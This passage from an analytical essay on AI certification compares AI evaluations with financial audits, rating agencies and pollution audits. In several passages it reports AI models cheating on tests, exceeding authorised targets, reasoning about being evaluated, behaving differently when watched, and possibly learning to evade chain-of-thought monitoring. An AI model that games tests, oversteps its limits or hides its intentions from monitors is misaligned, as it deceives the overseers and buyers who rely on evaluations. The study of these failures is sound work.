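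Suppose a certification scheme required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold by METR's standard method and above it by either of the other two methods. The scheme could adopt the standard method to get a consistent answer, just as accounting rules settle in advance how a company records a doubtful debt, but the right method depends on the claim being certified. A certifier should count cheating as failure when certifying that a model does honest work, but doing so could be badly misleading when certifying that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a model that breaks into the test environment has demonstrated some skill.

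An inaccurate measurement can still support a claim if the result is well within the limit. Orrin would pass its debt test even if its accounts understated the debt by 5%. METR similarly concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but its own three numbers were not enough to establish this, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

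### Records that exist before the examiner arrives

Orrin keeps accounts for its shareholders, its lenders and the tax office. An independent auditor checks them before an index provider looks at them, so the provider can screen more than 21,000 companies from a desk. The certifier of an AI system usually finds no comparable record of how the system behaves, so it has to produce one, often after inventing the test. Chowdhury gives the example of a carmaker that worried its AI system might distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered this, so the evaluators had to build a test.

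Benchmark designers sometimes save effort by reusing records that people made for another purpose. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, takes problems that volunteers fixed in open-source software. The model gets a description of the problem and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests hidden from the model. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers examining each one, and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

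The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem this time, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working fixes that were not written in one particular way. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

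The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones. The best models at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty tests could explain much of the remaining 19%, which had looked like a limit on the models' ability.

Other faults raised the scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

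OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The measured fault rate therefore depended on who reviewed the tasks. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, but the best models had scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests were so incomplete that they accepted unfinished fixes, and a certifier who relied on such tests could grant false passes.

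OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but it also published evidence that its models had seen the answers. Both audits suggest that a certifier should budget for checking its tests as well as running them.

### What access to non-public information can replace

An examiner can partly make up for missing public records by looking inside the company. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a risk questionnaire and described internal incidents. METR could not have obtained most of this as an ordinary customer.

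As conditions of access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was informally understood to cover only confidential material and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

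*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the leading developers should see much more, including model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and should interview staff. It grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The researchers recommend starting at AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors receive more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to matter. The researchers consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

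Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that conduct assessments, including METR, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and may gain from demand for deeper audits. This makes their admission that the two highest levels cannot currently be reached more credible. That limit means no current audit of a leading AI developer can rule out serious deception. Financial auditors also miss frauds, but they can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance. An AI developer's logs usually can't be checked against records held outside the company.

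Deep access also makes the choice of examiner harder. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including the audit of listed companies' accounts. Public bodies tended to take a larger part where checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies join in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. It would leave governance audits and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs largely to private firms under public oversight. The recommendation rests on how existing regimes divide the work, because the study did not measure which regimes worked best. It still suggests that a private voluntary scheme can most easily check the claims that need the least access.

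### An object that stays the same

Orrin's accounts for 2025 cover a year that is over, and two analysts who disagree about them are still reading the same document. An AI model, by contrast, can give different answers to the same question, and what it can do depends on the software around it, which developers call a harness. The harness passes material to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model remembers from one step to the next.

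ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the harness matters. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories.

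ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Both headline scores are valid, but comparing one with the other is misleading. The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same minimal conditions, which allows a fair comparison. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard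 harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compression. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings its products use. That is sensible for someone who wants to know how the product performs, but it also raises OpenAI's scores. ARC Prize has since decided to report both results with clear labels.

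A certifier can partly make up for the lack of a stable object to test by recording the exact model version, harness and settings, and by repeating each test to see how much the results vary. It should choose the set-up to suit the claim. Tarn, the imaginary seller of a customer-service agent, should submit the agent exactly as online shops use it. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous should be tested with the strongest set-up that a determined outsider could build. A certifier who treated Astra's score with the Standard harness as the limit of its ability would have underestimated that limit by 37 percentage points. In either case, the results support the claim only until the developer changes the model.

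### A rule for which errors matter

Auditors pursue only the material errors in a company's books, meaning those large enough to change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. If Orrin's bookkeeper had overlooked a $5m loan, the debt ratio would be 27.25% instead of 27%, and Orrin would still pass.

Index providers also have rules for borderline cases. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) sets the same 30% caps but averages market value over 24 months. If Orrin's shares had fallen recently and that average were $1,750m, its debt ratio would be 30.9%. A company that passed last time can stay in if it exceeds a cap by no more than two percentage points, unless it does so at three evaluations in a row. Whether Orrin was included would therefore depend on whether it had passed last time.

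AI failures can't be added up in a common unit. A hundred clumsy replies from Tarn's agent matter less than one shopper's address sent to a stranger. A small failure rate can also mean a large number of failures if many people use the system.

Suppose a certifier runs 3,000 tests for a serious failure and sees none. As with Tarn's data leaks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.1%. If the rate were higher, there would be a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the certifier cannot tell from these tests. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the certifier would need about three million tests without a failure.

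Even the 0.1% maximum holds only if the tests are independent and resemble a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real users write in a language the tests left out, and that the system fails one time in five for them. These users alone would bring the overall failure rate to 0.2%, twice the maximum, and running more of the same tests would never reveal it. Attackers' inputs resemble the sample even less, because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail.

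Variations on the same test also add less evidence than an equal number of independent tests. Suppose the certifier wrote 30 basic scenarios and had software produce 100 versions of each. If the system always passed or failed every version of a scenario together, the 3,000 results would be equivalent to only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. A grading program that overlooked half of all failures would double the original bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

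These calculations help to interpret a result that OpenAI published for Astra, from a test it had built of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. Very few trials are enough to show an improvement of that size, because a model that fails 48% of the time would pass ten independent trials in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But ten clean trials would leave an upper bound of 26% on Astra's own failure rate, and 60 would leave one of almost 5%. A "0%" in a certificate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials.

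A certification scheme can set its own materiality rule before testing begins. It could sort failures by severity, set a limit for each class and treat one confirmed failure in the worst class as grounds for refusal. The certificate could then state the number of tests, how the certifier chose them and the upper bound on the failure rate. People will still disagree about the classes. The 30% debt cap used in financial screening is also a convention, but everyone who applies it can measure debt in dollars.

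### A subject that does not react to the test

Reading Orrin's accounts does not change them. The company can react to a screen, for instance by repaying a loan just before the end of its financial year. Managers sometimes falsify accounts, but they have to decide to do so, and they risk prosecution. An AI model, by contrast, may behave better in a test than in ordinary use without anyone at the developer intending it, if the model detects a difference between the two.

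METR saw some cause for concern in how often GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about being evaluated. But it found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this misconduct, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Tests of an AI model are better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. A clean result for Orrin is simply good news, but one from a model that can recognise tests may reflect either good behaviour or concealment. A bad result is still informative, because a model that leaks data in a test has shown that it can leak data.

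Certifiers can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently when tested by making tests look like ordinary work, sampling real conversations and comparing the model's behaviour in both. They can also read the model's chain of thought for signs that it has recognised a test. This works only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing, and a developer that penalises suspicious reasoning in training may teach the model to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. It also says that outsiders cannot tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a developer's later training merely makes models better at evading this monitoring. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

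### Where finance has the same troubles

Some financial assessments are much weaker than Orrin's debt test. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are the best-documented example. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell together exactly. Different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of 0.99.

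The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the ratings differed. Differences in what the agencies included, or scope, accounted for 38% of the divergence. For example, one agency might consider a company's lobbying while another ignores it. The weights given to each category accounted for only 6%. The largest share, 56%, came from measuring the same thing in different ways. To judge how a company treats its workers, one agency might look at staff turnover and another at the number of lawsuits.

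An AI scheme could easily have the same problem. Two certifiers might agree that privacy matters and give it equal weight, but one might examine how Tarn stores its records while the other tries to trick the agent into revealing an address. Agreeing on headings and weights would remove little of their disagreement unless they also agreed on the tests.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores in individual categories. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The study does not show whether AI certifiers behave in the same way, but a scheme could guard against the effect by having different people review the documents and score the tests. Ratings shopping cannot explain the disagreement between agencies, because investors rather than the rated companies pay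 for ESG ratings, so honest raters can disagree widely even without that conflict of interest.

Common tests also have drawbacks. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate, and would discourage research on better ones. They say the existing ratings still contain useful information. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports their concern, since it became a standard measure and developers' models had seen some of the answers. A scheme can keep some of the benefit of a common test by fixing the method and pass mark while regularly replacing the questions and keeping the new ones secret.

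Ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis failed differently. Banks pooled thousands of American home loans and sold claims on the repayments. The safest claims would lose money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, and rating agencies gave many of them their highest grade. The agencies had a clear unit of measurement, plenty of records and statistical models. But the records came largely from years of rising house prices, and the models underestimated how many borrowers would default together if prices fell across the country. When prices did fall, top-rated securities suffered heavy losses. The issuers paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous, but the statistical error could have misled an honest agency too.

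Wrongly assuming that loans default independently can make a security look far safer than it is. In a simplified example, a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a security backed by the pool loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a one in 20 chance of a general fall in house prices, which raises every borrower's chance of default to 30%, and that each borrower's chance is otherwise about 3.7%. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is now about one in 20.

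Nobody could have found this by checking the arithmetic or looking at one loan at a time. AI systems have the same weakness wherever many products depend on one model. If a new trick works on the model inside Tarn's agent, it may work on the same day in every shop that uses the agent and in other companies' products built on that model. Testers would learn little about that risk from a thousand clean tests of each product if none of the tests included the trick.

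An index provider that screens a company reports how much debt it had, while an agency that rates mortgages predicts whether borrowers will repay. Certifying that an AI agent is safe is also a prediction, and AI certifiers have much shorter track records than the mortgage raters had.

### AI claims that can be checked as firmly as Orrin's debt

A few AI claims resemble the debt test because they concern records or fixed software instead of a model's future behaviour. Suppose Tarn says that no refund can exceed £20 because a separate payment program rejects larger amounts. An examiner can read the program's code, inspect its settings and try to send larger payments. The limit does not depend on the model's answers, which may vary, so another examiner with the same access should reach the same conclusion. An examiner can also compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that the model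 in use is the one the certifier tested.

A past test result can be nearly as firm as a finding about a company's finances if the certificate identifies the model version, the test harness, the questions and the scoring rule. Another certifier could repeat the test and expect a similar score, within the variation between runs. The claim is only that the model achieved this score on this test. A score can be repeatable even when the test is faulty, as SWE-bench Verified showed.

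| Claim | Evidence | Would a second examiner agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A payment program blocks refunds above £20 | Code, settings and attempted payments | Yes, for the same version |
| The agent scored 94% on a named test | Test logs and a repeat run under the same conditions | Yes, within the variation between runs |
| The agent wrongly refuses fewer than 2% of refund requests | Random sample of real requests, with human review | Mostly, if reviewers share a definition of "wrongly" |
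| The agent exposes personal data in fewer than one conversation in 100,000 | About 300,000 representative conversations without an exposure | Yes in principle, but few applicants could supply the evidence before the agent changed |
| The model cannot help with a dangerous task | Expert attempts with the strongest available set-up | Not reliably, since a better set-up may succeed |
| The model behaves equally well when nobody is testing it | Real-use samples, chains of thought and internal records | No, with current methods |

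The claims near the top of the table are usually narrower than buyers would like, but a scheme can sometimes replace a broad claim with a narrow one that still addresses the buyer's concern. No certifier can establish how often somebody will trick Tarn's agent into paying a refund. But an examiner can check that the payment program limits each refund to £20 and stops after 100 refunds a day. With those limits, a shop can lose at most £2,000 a day to such tricks, whatever the agent does.

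## Choosing and paying the certifier

In most voluntary schemes, the applicant chooses the certifier and pays its fee. If the certifier fails Tarn's AI customer-service agent, Tarn can hire a different certifier next year. The certifier therefore has a financial reason to pass the agent even if it does badly on the tests.

Credit rating agencies have worked under the same arrangement for decades. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes how it worked before the 2008 financial crisis. A bond issuer typically paid only for a rating it allowed the agency to publish, so the agency earned nothing from a rating the issuer rejected. In one sample of securities backed by risky mortgages, 12 banks brought in 80% of the business, so an agency could lose a lot of business by offending one of them. Agencies also sold related advice, including assessments before the formal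 rating.

AI certifiers face similar pressures. Certificates need annual audits or quarterly tests, so one satisfied applicant can bring years of income. Some certifiers, including AIUC, also help applicants prepare, so they have to criticise their own advice if a safeguard they recommended fails.

Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of the most advanced models also need the developer's cooperation to see its next model, and may avoid findings that could lose them that access. This applies even to an evaluator that charges nothing.

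### When a false pass pays

Bolton and colleagues model a rating agency that believes a bond is bad but can call it good and collect a fee, *F*. With probability *q*, the bond later defaults, and investors discover the lie and stop believing the agency, which then loses future profits worth *R*. The agency gains from inflating the rating when *F* > *qR*.

Suppose Tarn's certifier charges $50,000, all of it profit, and would lose $2 million of future profit in a scandal. A false pass is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. If Tarn would renew for five years and also buy $30,000 of advice each year, the certifier has $400,000 at stake, and a false pass is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The model also predicts more inflation for repeat and large customers. Bolton and colleagues cite studies in which agencies rated large issuers more favourably, and in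 which repeat issuers tended to stay with an agency that had given them a good early rating.

The chance of exposure may be small in AI. Tarn's agent could leak addresses for months before anyone noticed, and the certifier could then say it had tested an earlier version. Bolton and colleagues' model assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they call a somewhat extreme assumption. It is even less realistic for AI, where an honest certifier can easily miss a failure. Reputation therefore disciplines AI certifiers less than the model suggests, unless somebody else checks their work.

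Brundage and colleagues warn that a certifier may also be unconsciously biased towards results the client will like. AI evaluation leaves plenty of room for this bias because someone has to decide which failures count and whether a strange answer was harmful.

### What an honest certifier chooses to reveal

An honest certifier can still tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers that learn what a seller knows about its product and choose how much to pass on to buyers. He found that, in a range of settings, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether the product meets some minimum standard, and that it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

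A simplified example shows why. Suppose that AI agents are worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and that buyers assume an uncertified agent is worthless. If the certifier passes every agent worth more than $0, buyers will pay the average value, $50,000, for any certified agent. The certifier can charge almost that much, and every seller will pay. If it published each agent's exact value instead, its most profitable fee would still be $50,000, but only sellers of agents worth more than that would apply, and its income would halve.

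Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the example, a rival could attract the makers of the best agents by publishing exact values.

Two of the assumptions fit AI badly. Developers often don't know how safe their products are, and buyers don't assume the worst about an uncertified product when most products are uncertified. The prediction that certificates will be coarse fits better, and other models derive it differently. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner acting for society could improve outcomes by raising the standard.

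In Lizzeri's model, product quality is fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that a certificate has to reveal more when quality depends on the producer's effort, because otherwise the producer has no reason to improve. AI safety depends on effort, so a scheme meant to get developers to do more than the minimum should publish grades or scores, even if issuing only a pass would bring in more fees.

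Bolton and colleagues reach a different conclusion about competition. In their model, two truthful rating agencies serve the market worse than one, because the issuer can get two ratings and publish only the better one. But two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

The results differ mainly because Bolton and colleagues assume that issuers can hide a bad rating and that some investors take published ratings at face value. Voluntary AI certification resembles their model more closely than Lizzeri's, because an applicant can usually keep a failure quiet and many readers know only that a label exists. Adding certifiers is therefore unlikely to make certificates more informative unless applicants can no longer hide failures.

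### How shopping biases honest results

Certifier shopping can mislead readers even if every certifier is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that each agency's rating equals an asset's true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The issuer can buy two ratings and publish only the higher one.

If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the higher of two ratings exceeds the truth by about 0.56σ on average. For a simple product scored out of 100, σ might be 2 points and the bias with two certifiers about 1 point. For a complex product, σ might be 15 points and the bias about 8 points with two certifiers and 17 with five. Complexity therefore gives issuers more reason to shop and makes the rating they choose more misleading. An issuer that plans to shop may even gain from making its product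 more complex, because the ratings it can choose from will vary more.

Measurements of AI systems can vary enough for the choice of certifier to matter. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on which of three ways it counted cheating. Three honest certifiers could each have chosen a different method and reached a different verdict.

The effect has limits. Skreta and Veldkamp find that investors largely ignore ratings they know to be very noisy, so issuers no longer gain from buying more of them. The bias also depends on readers not allowing for shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp justify this assumption by supposing that investors learned to trust ratings when assets were simpler and had not yet noticed that assets had become more complex. The assumption seems at least as plausible for AI, since buyers are used to audits and safety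 marks from industries where two examiners usually agree.

With pass/fail certificates, the same problem depends on how many attempts an applicant can make. Suppose each certifier passes an unsafe product 20% of the time, independently of the others. If an applicant with an unsafe product can try *n* certifiers and publish one pass, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^*n*. Suppose also that each certifier passes a safe product 90% of the time and that half of all applicants have unsafe products.

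| Attempts allowed | Unsafe products that get a certificate | Safe products that get one | Share of certificates held by unsafe products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 40% |

No certifier became more lenient between the first row and the last. A reader who sees one certificate cannot tell which row applies.

The calculation assumes that certifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to pass and fail the same products, and a second attempt would help an unsafe applicant less. But an applicant can learn from a failure. If the first certifier shows Tarn the prompts that fooled its agent, Tarn may be able to block them without fixing the underlying weakness, which would improve its chances with the next certifier.

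### What compulsory disclosure changes

Suppose instead that certifiers have to publish every attempt, including failures. An unsafe product still passes within three attempts 49% of the time, but it passes on the first attempt only 20% of the time. It fails twice and then passes 12.8% of the time, while a safe product does so only 0.9% of the time. A reader should therefore put the chance that a product is unsafe at 93% if it passed after two failures, and at 18% if it passed on the first attempt.

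This inference works only if the product stayed the same between attempts. An applicant that failed, repaired its agent and passed has done what a good scheme should encourage, so the record should show which version each certifier tested and what the applicant changed.

A scheme could also require a product to pass with two out of three certifiers. With the same certifiers as before, this rule would cut the share of unsafe products that are certified to about 10%, while 97% of safe products would still be certified. It would involve three fees instead of one. Bolton and colleagues consider a similar rule for bonds, under which issuers would have to buy a rating from both agencies.

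The duty to disclose should begin when a certifier first tests the product, and the certifier should collect its fee before it knows the result. Otherwise, an AI applicant could use a trial assessment to learn its likely result before deciding whether to pay for certification. Skreta and Veldkamp describe a similar practice among issuers, who obtain private opinions called "shadow ratings" before deciding whether to pay for a published rating.

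In a 2008 settlement with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, the three largest rating agencies agreed to charge upfront. Bolton and colleagues calculate that this would remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but not the issuers' ability to hide bad ones, so they would add compulsory disclosure. They also note that an agency paid upfront may do as little work as possible, and conclude that somebody has to supervise its methods.

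Even complete disclosure doesn't stop an applicant from choosing a lenient certifier. Suppose that five certifiers pass 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of unsafe products. An applicant with an unsafe product that knows these rates would choose the last certifier and have a 50% chance of passing at its first attempt, with no failures to disclose. If the scheme assigned certifiers at random, that chance would fall to 23%.

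### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an examiner comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked on it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Strict rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were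 evidently not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
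- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

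The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result. But some dishonest reporting remained. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above those limits. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues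 capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that it helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers, and without repeat readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

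### What may not carry over to AI

The repeat readings worked because pollution is measurable, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures on the same outlet pipe. A scheme could do something similar with AI if it kept the exact version of Tarn's agent, its tools and its settings, and asked a second certifier to repeat a random sample of tests. But honest evaluators can disagree when a test requires judgement. If the scheme paid certifiers for agreeing with the second certifier, they might avoid new tests that the second certifier was unlikely to use. It would be safer to pay a bonus only for results that another certifier can reproduce, and to reward newly discovered failures separately.

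Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's factories, although many failed to submit one, and the regulator could cut off their water and electricity. In a voluntary scheme, an applicant that dislikes its assigned certifier can withdraw or join a scheme that lets it choose. A strict scheme may then attract good applicants and lose bad ones, which is useful if readers of the certificates can tell the two schemes apart. If they can't, the strict scheme just loses income. Large customers could prevent this by accepting only certificates from schemes that assign the certifier.

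A lottery also needs enough competent certifiers. Forty-two firms audited the Gujarat factories in the first year, and more auditors wanted to join the new system than it could use. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI. A random draw for a test of biological risk might pick a firm with no expertise in biology. Tests of ordinary products such as Tarn's agent are more routine, so a scheme could probably find enough competent certifiers for those.

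The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to a voluntary AI scheme, because it depended on a regulator that punished bad readings. In a voluntary scheme, an applicant that the certifier truthfully reports as failing just does not get the label. That may be enough to make Tarn repair its agent if shops insist on the label, but not if they barely notice it.

### Who else could choose and pay

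Most current proposals for overseeing frontier AI would still let developers choose and pay their certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI republished in 2026, examines bills and laws under which governments would license private organisations to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain these certifiers, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five of them. Supporters argue that private certifiers understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will keep their standards high. The essay objects that because developers would typically select and pay the certifiers, the certifiers would also compete to please them.

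In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues compare this risk with how financial auditors rubber-stamped accounts before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives but recommend only research for now because there is so little evidence.

**Assignment by a regulator or by lottery** stops applicants from choosing a lenient certifier. It is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and a private scheme can adopt it without a new law. The scheme owner would collect a standard fee when Tarn applied, draw a qualified certifier by lot and pay the certifier regardless of the result. But the scheme owner still wants applicants, so it might keep strict certifiers off the list. An outside body should therefore oversee the draw.

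**An industry levy** stops a certifier's income from depending on any one applicant. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. For example, a 0.1% levy on companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, which is of the same order as the £66 million a year that the UK's AI Security Institute receives. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee on each large training run, based on risk as modelled by independent experts. A levy needs either a law or an agreement among competitors, and whoever spends the money can favour particular certifiers. If an industry body spends it, the largest developers may still influence certifiers collectively.

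**Insurers** lose money if they underestimate how dangerous a product is. AI Frontiers' essay favours compulsory liability insurance for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services". But an insurer worries only about losses it may have to pay. Suppose a policy covers Tarn for up to $10 million and the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1,000. It would worry just as much about a one in 100 chance of a $100,000 mistake.

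Insurers also need records of past losses, and few exist for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies. It recommends a national incident database to supply the missing data and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. Until insurers have that data, they can contribute more to schemes that cover common, measurable failures, such as wrongly paid refunds, than to judgements about catastrophic risk.

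Philanthropy already pays for part of frontier AI evaluation. A donor-funded evaluator doesn't need the developer's fee, although it usually needs access to the developer's models. Donors can also change their priorities, and few will want to pay for thousands of routine tests of customer-service agents. Their money would be more useful for checking a random sample of other certifiers' work. Publishing a single certifier's failure might make many others more careful, as long as they couldn't predict which products would be checked.

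**Buyers** could also pay the certifier. Rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying is thought to have undermined the business by letting investors share ratings for free. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors pay reduces the bias from ratings shopping, but free-riding could destroy the market. Large AI customers might solve this by sharing the cost of tests they all need.

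A pooled fee with a lottery and random back-checks seems most practical for certifying products like Tarn's. Applicants would still finance the scheme, but none could reward an individual certifier for a pass. Frontier models are harder to certify because few people can test them and the developer controls access. Donors or a levy should pay for at least some of their testing, under standard terms that prevent developers from granting access only to evaluators they like.

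### AIUC as tester, certifier and insurer

AIUC, which tests and certifies AI agents under its own standard, also works in insurance. An AIUC employee, in a post for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes the company as one of several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated AI cover.

The argument for combining certification with insurance is that the certifier's mistakes would then cost it money. An ordinary certifier that passes a dangerous agent keeps its fee and may never hear of the consequences, whereas one that also insures the agent receives the claims and has to pay them. This gives it a reason to test carefully, retest after changes and learn from failures across all its customers. Claims would also give it records of actual harm, which tests before release cannot provide.

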